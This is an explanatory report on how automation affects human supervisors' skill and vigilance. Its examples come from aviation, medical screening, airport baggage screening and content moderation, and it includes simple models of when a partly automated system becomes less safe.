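| Rotation and shorter watches | Attention | Airport records and a simulated task |
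| Handing part of the task back | Attention, and skill if it happens often | A laboratory flight task |

### Flying by hand

Regulators have worried about pilots' dependence on automation for three decades. In 1996 a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. In 2013 the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand, although it estimated that crews used automation for 90% of flight time. The FAA also had not made sure that airlines' training focused enough on manual flying.

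In its current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks airlines to encourage hand flying on passenger flights, including whole departures and arrivals at least occasionally. The captain decides when, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence for the number, and research on skill loss has not yet established one. This is all advice, but US regulations do require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed readings, which the Air France 447 crew had never practised at high altitude.

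EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is also voluntary but more cautious. It encourages hand flying in training and, where feasible, on passenger flights, but recommends that each airline carefully assess when this is safe. It also recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to check whether their pilots are flying less precisely.

Airlines follow such advice unevenly. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Of those who answered the question, 36% said their airline supported hand flying without restrictions, ranging from 57% in Europe to 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. More than half of those who answered another question (1,650 of 3,113) said they never flew an approach with the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all off. Simulator sessions typically included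 about 30 minutes of hand flying. The pilots were volunteers and answered before the FAA issued its current guidance, so these shares may not match those among all pilots today.

EASA wants airlines to study flight data, but some pilots told IATA that they leave the autopilot on because managers punish crews whose recordings show a deviation. Training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines described a similar fear in a later survey, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Thirty per cent of them also said they knew little about how well their own pilots fly by hand. An airline could remove much of the fear at little cost by using the recordings for training and never for discipline, as IATA recommends.

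The evidence for practice comes mainly from comparisons of working pilots, in which those who had recently flown more by hand flew more precisely. The kind of practice also matters. In Casner's study, rehearsing a few familiar faults did not seem to help pilots with surprise ones. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had two groups of pilots rehearse control problems in a simulator. One group knew what was coming, while the other faced varied problems without warning. The second group coped better with a new failure that neither group expected. The FAA now also recommends surprise exercises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

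In the IATA survey, 1,724 pilots disagreed that simulator training alone is enough to improve hand flying, and 1,031 agreed. The largest US pilots' union wants regular hand flying throughout a pilot's career, according to Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*. The union campaigns against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing how much pilots' skills matter.

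### Working without AI in a clinic

No health regulator appears to require doctors to work regularly without AI, but the colonoscopy centres in Yokohama and Poland had a similar arrangement because they used AI for only some examinations. Detection without AI stayed steady in Yokohama and fell in Poland. If AI caused the fall in Poland, alternating between examinations with and without it did not prevent that fall.

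Scheduling sessions without AI to keep radiologists in practice would also disadvantage some patients. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with the software than without it, so a woman screened during one of these sessions would have a somewhat lower chance of an early diagnosis.

Programmes can use old images to keep radiologists in practice. British mammogram readers already work through test cases of this kind, which are medicine's closest equivalent to a pilot's simulator session. Alternatively, radiologists could read each new case unaided, then look at the software's marks before deciding. This would give them practice on every case while still giving every patient the benefit of the software.

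### False threats in real luggage

Rare targets are an extreme problem for airport screeners, who may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The idea predates airport security. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a psychologist who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and factory inspectors.

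A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button. If it is a fake threat added to the image, a message says so, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a screener who misses a fake threat is also told. Screeners therefore see threats often enough to expect them and learn about their mistakes at once, and the airport gets a running catch rate for each screener.

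Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million false threat images. The software put one of these images in 2.9% of bags. If the images were hard enough, about 100 of them, spread over some 3,400 bags, could roughly separate the better screeners from the worse. An airport should have more evidence before it sends individuals for retraining, which took about 210 images on average.

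The researchers also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. But screeners did better on the false threats than on the real items, so the scores probably overstate how many real items a screener will catch.

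These records show that planted threats can measure how well people detect real ones, but not whether planting them improves detection, because the airport had no comparison group working without them. Evidence of improvement comes mainly from the laboratory. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback, and the participants then missed fewer rare targets. They had become more willing to report a target, which tends to increase false alarms as well. The benefit at an airport may be smaller, because one threat in 34 bags is much rarer than the targets in those bursts.

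Screeners might learn to spot the false threats used to test them and stop looking for real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this by showing 83 screeners 600 images from a real airport, with and without the false threat. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so screeners were mostly looking for threats.

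Easy bags distorted the detection rate more. It was about 10 percentage points lower when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the bags with little in them. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so airports should put more of their false threats in cluttered bags. They also need to replace the images regularly. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. Airports still need covert tests because, without them, screeners might assume that a bag is safe once they know it contains no false threat.

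A breast-screening programme could mix old mammograms showing cancers that its software had missed into radiologists' regular work. This would directly measure how often radiologists catch such cancers, whereas ordinary records can't show this until the missed cancers come to light. If a radiologist read 4,500 examinations a year and 1% of them were planted, it would take about two years to estimate that radiologist's catch rate to within 10 percentage points. A department of ten could estimate its average in under three months. The programme would have to make sure that nobody mistook a planted case for a real patient, and watch for an increase in false alarms. Nothing similar is possible on public roads, because a planted hazard would put people in danger.

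### Deciding before the machine does

Delaying a machine's suggestions is a simpler way to keep people from following wrong ones. The interface can ask for the person's own answer first, make them wait, or show the suggestion only on request. People who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the machine's answer.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested all three designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than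 people who don't, so the operators who most need them may benefit least.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with AI. Some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall.

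Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a person catches one of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules it once. The pair gets 95 cases right. If judging first leads the person to catch two mistakes but wrongly overrule the machine three times, the pair gets 94 right. Judging first is most useful where the machine makes many mistakes or where missing a mistake is much worse than wrongly overruling the machine.

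Hospitals already use versions of this design, such as the delayed marks in MASAI and the safety-net alert in PRAIM, but neither study tested how much the order contributed to the results.

The time added by a forced pause is more predictable. Ten seconds on each of the 61,248 readings in MASAI's software group would have added 170 hours. If a reading takes a minute, the software saved about 800 hours, so the pause would use up roughly a fifth of that. Requiring radiologists to give their own answer before seeing the machine's adds less time if they would have formed one anyway. It might also preserve skill, since the person does the whole task each time, but these experiments were too short to show this. After a few months, busy people might start entering a careless first answer just to see the machine's.

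### Showing doubt and handing work back

If an operator cannot check everything equally carefully, the machine can help by flagging where it is likely to be wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts the software's verdicts on mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. For uncertain cases, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. This might prevent the harm that Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists saw uncertain estimates.

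Radiologists found 95% of the cancers with this system, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided. However, the test contained far more cancer than real screening does; about a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer. A standard measure of overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods, so part of the gain may have come from readers becoming more willing to call an image suspicious. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the system needs larger studies. Such a display also cannot alert readers to a mistake when the software gives its wrong answer a high confidence rating.

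Rotation is meant to end a watch before attention fades. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes, moving between the X-ray screen and other jobs at the checkpoint. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) used records of planted threats and found that detection got worse during longer spells at the screen when bags were arriving quickly. However, in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no clear decline over a full hour of a simulated task. Rotation needs little extra staffing when the other jobs have to be done anyway, but it needs much more for a test driver, since somebody else has to take the wheel.

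Part of the task can also be returned to the operator for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight task like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. People monitored an automatic system for 40 minutes and caught few of its failures. Some of them then handled the engine faults themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the improvement was presumably in attention. Taking over part of the task every day would also give operators practice.

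People may also check an AI's work more willingly when they find the job worthwhile. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to make sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, and a person who checks only for the usual mistakes could overlook a new kind.

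### Who pays for the practice

Critics object that practice takes up some of the work time that organisations bought automation to save. Suppose a programme used MASAI's method but reserved one clinic day in ten for double reading without software. For the same number of women, radiologists would do about 66,000 readings instead of the trial's 61,000, and the saving in readings would fall from 44% to 40%. The extra work also recurs every year, and its benefit shrinks as the software improves. If software misses one cancer per 1,000 women, training radiologists to catch 60% of those missed cancers instead of 40% finds one more cancer per 5,000 women, but only one more per 50,000 if the software misses one per 10,000.

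Supporters of investing in operators can reply that the programme keeps most of its saving. It already pays the radiologist's salary, which buys little protection if the radiologist can no longer find what the software misses. Some practice takes no extra working time, since a pilot who flies an approach by hand is already on duty. Simulator time may also become cheaper. EASA is changing its rules to match training tasks to devices with the right capabilities, including extended-reality equipment, according to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'*. A simple device might be enough for practising navigation and fault diagnosis, the mental skills that pilots lose soonest.

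As critics point out, machines are improving, and at some point the money spent on keeping a human backstop competent would save more lives elsewhere. A programme might then do better to let the machine work alone. Until the machine is good enough for that, cutting operators' practice while keeping them in place saves money mainly by making them a worse backstop.

This reply works for airlines and hospitals, which employ their operators and can schedule their training. Private drivers have no employer to schedule theirs. A carmaker could program its cars to hand the steering back to the driver for ten minutes in every hour, but customers who had paid for automated steering would probably resent it, and some would buy a different car.

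## When partial automation makes the whole less safe

A system does not necessarily become more dangerous when its supervisor catches fewer failures, because the machine may also fail less often. The result depends on which changes faster, and a small model helps to compare them. The model's numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *o* the false-override rate, meaning the share of the machine's right answers that the person overrules. If a missed failure and a false override do equal harm, the share of cases that end badly is

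*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*o*.

Without the supervisor it would be *m*, so the supervisor helps only if

*c* > *o*(1 − *m*) ÷ *m*.

The same condition decides whether a pair is more accurate than its machine, except that *m* now counts failures instead of right answers.

Suppose supervisors wrongly overrule the machine in 0.1% of the cases it gets right. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, the supervisors need to catch only about 10% of its failures to prevent more errors than they cause. If it fails in 0.1% of cases, they need to catch 99.9%. If it fails much less often than that, even a supervisor who caught every failure would cause more errors than they prevented.

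But missed failures usually do more harm than false overrides. A driver who takes the wheel needlessly rarely crashes, and recalling a healthy woman for tests does less harm than missing a cancer. If a missed failure is 20 times as harmful as a false override, the required catch rate for the better machine falls from 99.9% to about 5%.

### A better machine with a weaker backstop

Now suppose that people catch a smaller share of failures as the machine improves, and leave out false overrides for the moment.

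| Machine's failure rate | Catch rate | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.07% |

The second machine fails half as often as the first, but the person misses three times as large a share of its failures (30% instead of 10%), so more get through. With the third machine the person misses seven times as large a share as at the start, but the machine fails only a tenth as often, so fewer get through. In general, harm rises when the share of missed failures grows by a larger factor than the machine's failure rate shrinks:

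(1 − *c*₂) ÷ (1 − *c*₁) > *m*₁ ÷ *m*₂,

where 1 stands for the old machine and 2 for the new one.

This effect is limited because a supervisor can at worst miss all of a machine's failures. The first pair lets 0.10% of cases go wrong, so a machine that fails less often than that is safer even if its supervisor catches nothing. Only machines with failure rates between 0.10% and 1% can make the pair less safe.

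The second machine would also be more dangerous without its supervisor, since 0.5% of cases would go wrong instead of 0.15%. If an upgrade makes the pair less safe, that is a good reason to delay the upgrade or retrain the person, but a poor reason to remove the person. The third machine is safer alone once false overrides are counted again. At a rate of 0.1%, they bring the pair's total to 0.17%, compared with 0.10% for the machine alone.

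### Time without the machine

Machines also break down, and many organisations use them for only some cases. Suppose assistance adds *g* points to performance when it is on, but relying on it costs people *d* points when it is off. If it is off for a share *u* of cases, the overall change is (1 − *u*)*g* − *ud*, which is a loss once

*u* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*).

The value for *d* comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, in which Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rate was 6 percentage points lower after their centres introduced AI. The calculation assumes that the software caused the whole drop. For *g*, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which pooled 44 randomised trials and found that software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. With these values, the software does harm overall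 if doctors work without it in more than 57% of examinations. That threshold falls from 83% to 43% as the Polish loss rises across its confidence interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Hospital software should not be out of order that often. But a hospital may have the software in only half its rooms, and the Polish doctors worked without it in 47% of examinations after it was introduced.

The gain may also be smaller in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised trial at seven hospitals, the rates were 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without, though with 497 patients the trial could have missed a gain of 8 points.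 The gain may also depend on the product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* estimates that ENDO-AID, the system the Polish centres used, multiplies the detection rate by 1.26, which would raise the Polish rate of 28.4% by about 7.4 points.

| Source of the estimated gain | Gain when on | Overall loss if off for more than |
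|---|---|---|
| 44 pooled trials | 8.0 points | 57% |
| Trials of the product used in Poland | 7.4 points | 55% |
| Ordinary practice | 2.2 points | 27% |
| Seven-hospital trial | 0.7 points | 10% |

Doctors who already find many adenomas may gain least from detection software. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested such software in 1,356 people at centres with high detection rates and could show only that colonoscopy with it was no worse than colonoscopy without it (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*).

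Trials may also overstate *g*. If using the software had already weakened the doctors in the comparison groups, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the trials measured the sum of *g* and *d*. An apparent gain of 8 points would then be a real gain of 2 plus a loss of 6, and the threshold would be 25%.

The Polish figures are worse than that. A gain of 8 points and a loss of 6 would have raised the centres' overall detection rate by about 1.4 points. Instead, the rate across all examinations, with and without the software, fell by about 4.5 points, to 24.0%. The software may not have caused all of that drop. If *d* is close to zero, as the later Norwegian and Japanese studies suggest, any gain makes the software worthwhile, however often it is off.

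But most adenomas never become cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, software raised detection of advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The Polish doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas after the software was introduced, so both the gain and the loss may be small for the growths that matter most.

### Safer on average, worse in an outage

An organisation can let its staff's skills fade without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find them unaided. The organisation foresees that skills will fade and bears the full cost of every error. But skilled staff have less to add while a better checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

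| Quality of the checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the checker is out of action 20% of the time. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. These results depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose, so the direction is more informative than the exact percentages.

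The average is a reasonable guide if errors arrive at a steady rate, but not if errors are more common during outages, as when a software change both introduces faults and stops the checker from working. Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum catch rate for outages, which an organisation can do without knowing how often outages will happen. In their example, requiring staff to find at least half the errors raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and does not change them for the other two.

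Retraining staff after the checker fails may come too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Accepting more false alarms for a while helps sooner. If the staff with the best checker let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, they find 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%.

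### Multiplying two failure rates

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. A common mistake in such arguments is to multiply the machine's failure rate by the person's. If software misses 10% of cancers and radiologists miss 10%, this calculation puts the share missed by both at only 1%.

The correct calculation multiplies the machine's failure rate by the share of *those failures* that the person misses while working with the machine. The person's miss rate before automation can differ from that share, because the machine's failures may be unusually hard cases and the person may have changed since.

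Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cancers are faint and 900 are clear, and that the software and a radiologist working alone each miss 55% of the faint ones and 5% of the clear ones, or 100 in all. Of the 100 that the software misses, 55 are faint and 45 are clear. The radiologist misses about 30 of those faint cancers and 2 of the clear ones, so both miss about 32, more than three times the 10 expected from multiplying their 10% miss rates. If having the software also makes the radiologist search less, and so miss 80% of the faint cancers and 10% of the clear ones, the total is nearly 50.

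The correlation between the two sets of mistakes in the first calculation is only 0.25, but the same correlation has a much larger effect when failures are rare. If the machine and the person each fail in 1% of cases, multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail in 0.01% of cases. A correlation of 0.25 raises this to about 0.26%, or 26 times as many. Safety cases tend to involve rare failures, so the error from multiplying the rates matters most there.

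Both problems occur in mammography. In the Córdoba trial, both radiologists spotted only one of the 11 cancers that the software would have missed, and just one of the two spotted each of the other ten. The readers were therefore right in 12 of 22 readings, or 55%, and any cancers that both missed would lower the true figure. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed about twice as large a share of the cancers that the software missed when they used it as when they read unaided. A safety case based on the unaided miss rate would have underestimated misses by about a factor of two, even if it had used exactly the right images.

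Another kind of shared blind spot can come from the way people use a machine. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how AI models told to look for one thing can leave out a hazard they would otherwise have reported. The person who set the task is probably looking for the same thing. The paper argues that the model's narrowed focus and the person's compound each other, although it infers the person's part from earlier research on automation bias.

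People and machines can also have different weaknesses, as Google's mammography software and the human readers did, so a pair may do better than multiplication predicts. Gan and Gan describe a way to check how much two sources overlap. Suppose staff alone find 50% of errors and a checker alone finds about 80%, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If their evidence is independent and the staff use all of it, standard detection theory predicts they will find 91% together at the same false-alarm rate. If they find fewer, the evidence overlaps or the staff are using the checker poorly, perhaps by deferring to it. The comparison works best when the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail discards information.

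### What the laboratory evidence supports

The model holds only if people catch fewer failures as machines do more, and there is some evidence that they do. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A machine that chooses an action has a higher degree of automation than one that only analyses the situation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results and scored how consistently performance changed with each step up in automation, from −1 (it always fell) to +1 (it always rose).

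The score was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on in the system, scored −0.29. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared machines that analyse with machines that choose. Performance there scored +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, though few of the six included a breakdown.

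*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls a similar problem the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. In terms of the model, *c* falls as *m* falls.

Neither result shows that the whole system becomes less safe. We would need to know how steeply the catch rate falls, and a ranking scores a 2% drop the same as a 50% drop. The experiments also varied how much of the task the machine did rather than how often it failed, and 14 of the 18 used students.

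In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other. For the others, it changed an aircraft's altitude by itself. Each version missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms. That delay may not matter to an air traffic controller who spots a conflict minutes ahead, but it is far too long for a driver.

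### The dispute over expert crews

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect came from a study in a nuclear power plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) asked licensed operating crews to carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory tasks a poor basis for predicting what happens in a control room.

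Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation) that the study was not a proper test because a valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided the crews through the procedure kept working. One would expect good software to help with a stuck valve. They added that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not what the readings were, that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that the crews reported feeling more out of touch with more automation.

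The point about the valve is convincing, so the study is weak evidence of how well people catch a machine's own failures, which is what *c* measures. But there is still very little evidence that the effect is as strong in experts as in students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers define failure too narrowly or too broadly, and they use three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition. On the 737 MAX, for instance, the MCAS software worked as designed but acted on a false sensor reading, and anyone estimating *m* has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

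### Is there a dangerous middle?

In the model, some levels of partial automation can be less safe than either no automation or full automation. Suppose a person working alone fails in 0.12% of cases. The first pair in the table of falling catch rates fails less often (0.10%), the second pair fails more often (0.15%), and the third machine fails less often even without a supervisor (0.10%). A society moving from the person to the third machine would go through a period when its system was less safe than before or after.

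Unless the supervisor wrongly overrides the machine, partial automation can make the whole less safe only while the machine alone fails more often than a person alone. Once the machine fails less often, the system is safer than the person was, even if the supervisor catches none of its failures. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars already fail less often than human drivers on city streets, but a Level 2 car that cannot be trusted without a driver probably does not.

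In some fields, partial automation does not appear to reduce safety. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people who let a computer find the target but kept control of the weapon tracked better than those who did everything by hand, and responded faster on a monitoring task than those with full automation. MASAI's radiologists also found more cancers with software than without it. In consumer cars, researchers have found little clear effect in either direction. The danger seems greatest where failures are rare, come without warning and leave only seconds to respond, as in Uber's test car in Tempe.

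Using less automation makes failures less harmful but also gives up some of the benefit, according to slides on human-machine teaming published by the National Academies. Another option is to give each person more machines. In a comment on Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, Steve Waldman suggested that an operator responsible for 50 drones would have to intervene often enough to stay in practice. That could work if the drones alert the operator when they need help, but otherwise the operator would have to monitor all 50 to notice failures.

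The danger may also appear later, if the next generation of supervisors has never done the job by hand, as Bainbridge feared. A trial in the first few years would then measure the catch rate at its highest. Macroresilience points out that returning to manual operation would also be difficult. In the example above, the people who achieved the person-alone rate of 0.12% may have retired by then.

### Measuring where it lies

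To find the dangerous range in a real field, researchers would need the machine's failure rate, the catch rate and the false-override rate for each version, and the failure rate of similar people doing similar work alone. They would also need to repeat the measurements over several years and include people who had never done the job by hand. Surveys of how much operators trust the machine would not be enough because, according to the same slides, trust is often only weakly related to how much people rely on it.

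If staff catch 70% of a machine's failures, about 100 failures are enough to estimate that rate to within 9 percentage points. A machine that fails in 0.5% of cases takes 20,000 cases to produce 100 failures, and one that fails in 0.1% takes 100,000. A programme that can safely plant errors can get an estimate much sooner. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones are enough for a useful estimate of how well staff detect errors, but too few to show a small loss of skill from one period to the next.

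A large fleet of cars produces enough failures without anyone planting them. If a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, a million miles of supervised driving would contain about 100. The carmaker would have to record whether the system was on, when the driver intervened and what the car would otherwise have done. It would also have to count the mistakes that nobody corrected but that caused no crash, since these appear in neither crash records nor intervention records.

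## Content review, where volume and harm to workers weigh on the choice

In content review, failures are common enough to measure, but people often disagree about which decisions were failures. There is also far more content than people could review alone. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Reading them at 20 seconds each would fill about 260,000 eight-hour shifts. Platforms therefore have to automate much of the work, and the dispute is about which decisions should still go to a person.

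### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a picture or video, software first compares its digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints from known illegal material, such as images of child abuse. Cropping or compressing the file changes the fingerprint only slightly. This step finds only copies of material that someone has already identified.

A classifier, a program trained on earlier decisions, estimates how likely a post is to break each rule. The platform may immediately remove a post with a very high score. Less certain cases go into a queue for human reviewers, along with posts that users have reported. Reviewers often have only 10 to 30 seconds to decide, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). If the post's author appeals, a reviewer or another program checks it again. When reviewers keep seeing cases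 that the rules don't cover, the platform's policy staff revise the rules.

It is easier to let software act alone in content review because a platform can restore a post that it removed by mistake, whereas nobody can undo a crash. But the right answer is less stable than in the other tasks. If a platform changes its policy on insults, it also changes which of its past decisions were correct, while a screening programme's decisions have no effect on whether a patient has a tumour.

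### The injury to reviewers

Reviewing can harm the reviewer even when nobody makes a mistake, which gives automation an argument that it lacks in driving, flying and radiology.

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 reviewers at a company that serves the entertainment industry. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Reviewers who saw distressing material daily scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point scale than those who saw it less than once a month. Weekly or monthly exposure made almost no difference.

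The survey had no comparison group in other jobs and covered reviewers at only one point in time, so it cannot show that the material caused the distress. Some reviewers had come from customer support, and half of these said their wellbeing had improved. But the surveyed reviewers had been in the job for only 21 months on average, and the worst affected may already have left. An earlier online survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of reviewers, but traumatised people may have been more willing to answer it.

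In a more severe case that went to court, Facebook agreed in 2020 to a $52 million settlement with current and former reviewers in the United States over trauma, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Facebook to pay $52 m settlement for trauma to content reviewers* (2020). More than 11,000 people qualified, and some could receive up to $50,000, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook*. The average is about $4,700 each before legal fees.

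In Kenya, a senior hospital psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions in more than 140 Facebook reviewers, according to Stockwell's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). Lawyers filed the diagnoses in a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner, and its contractor. The diagnoses are evidence of serious harm but cannot show how common it is, because the people examined were not a random sample. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the court postponed its rulings in two related cases in February 2026.

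Outsourcing makes it harder for reviewers to hold a platform responsible. Ireland's High Court ruled that reviewers who had worked for German and Spanish contractors could not sue in Ireland, although Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, according to the Irish Examiner's *Facebook content moderators unable to pursue actions for psychological injuries in Ireland*. Reviewers in Ghana have also begun legal action, and the company that owns their employer disputes their claims, according to Africanews (2025).

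### How language models compare with reviewers

Meta says its software is now better than its reviewers. WYSU (2025), a public radio station, reported that Meta said in 2025 that language models were outperforming people "for select policy areas". In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. In a March announcement, Meta (2026) said that early versions caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta did not explain there how it chose the test posts or decided which answers were right.

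Outside researchers have found smaller advantages or none. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared language models with the moderators of the social network Bluesky. The models agreed with the moderators on 84% to 98% of posts. On whether a post was rude, they agreed with the moderators 84% to 91% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 83% to 92% of the time. So for rudeness, replacing a person with a model adds about as much disagreement as replacing them with another person.

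*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested whether models could judge which content is suitable to appear beside advertisements. People did better in every category on a score that combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged items that break the rule. Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded people's sensitivity in two categories, but scored lower there because they raised more false alarms. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, erred the other way and failed to flag nearly a fifth of harmful content, while one of Meta's small models tended to flag everything. Larger and newer models may do better.

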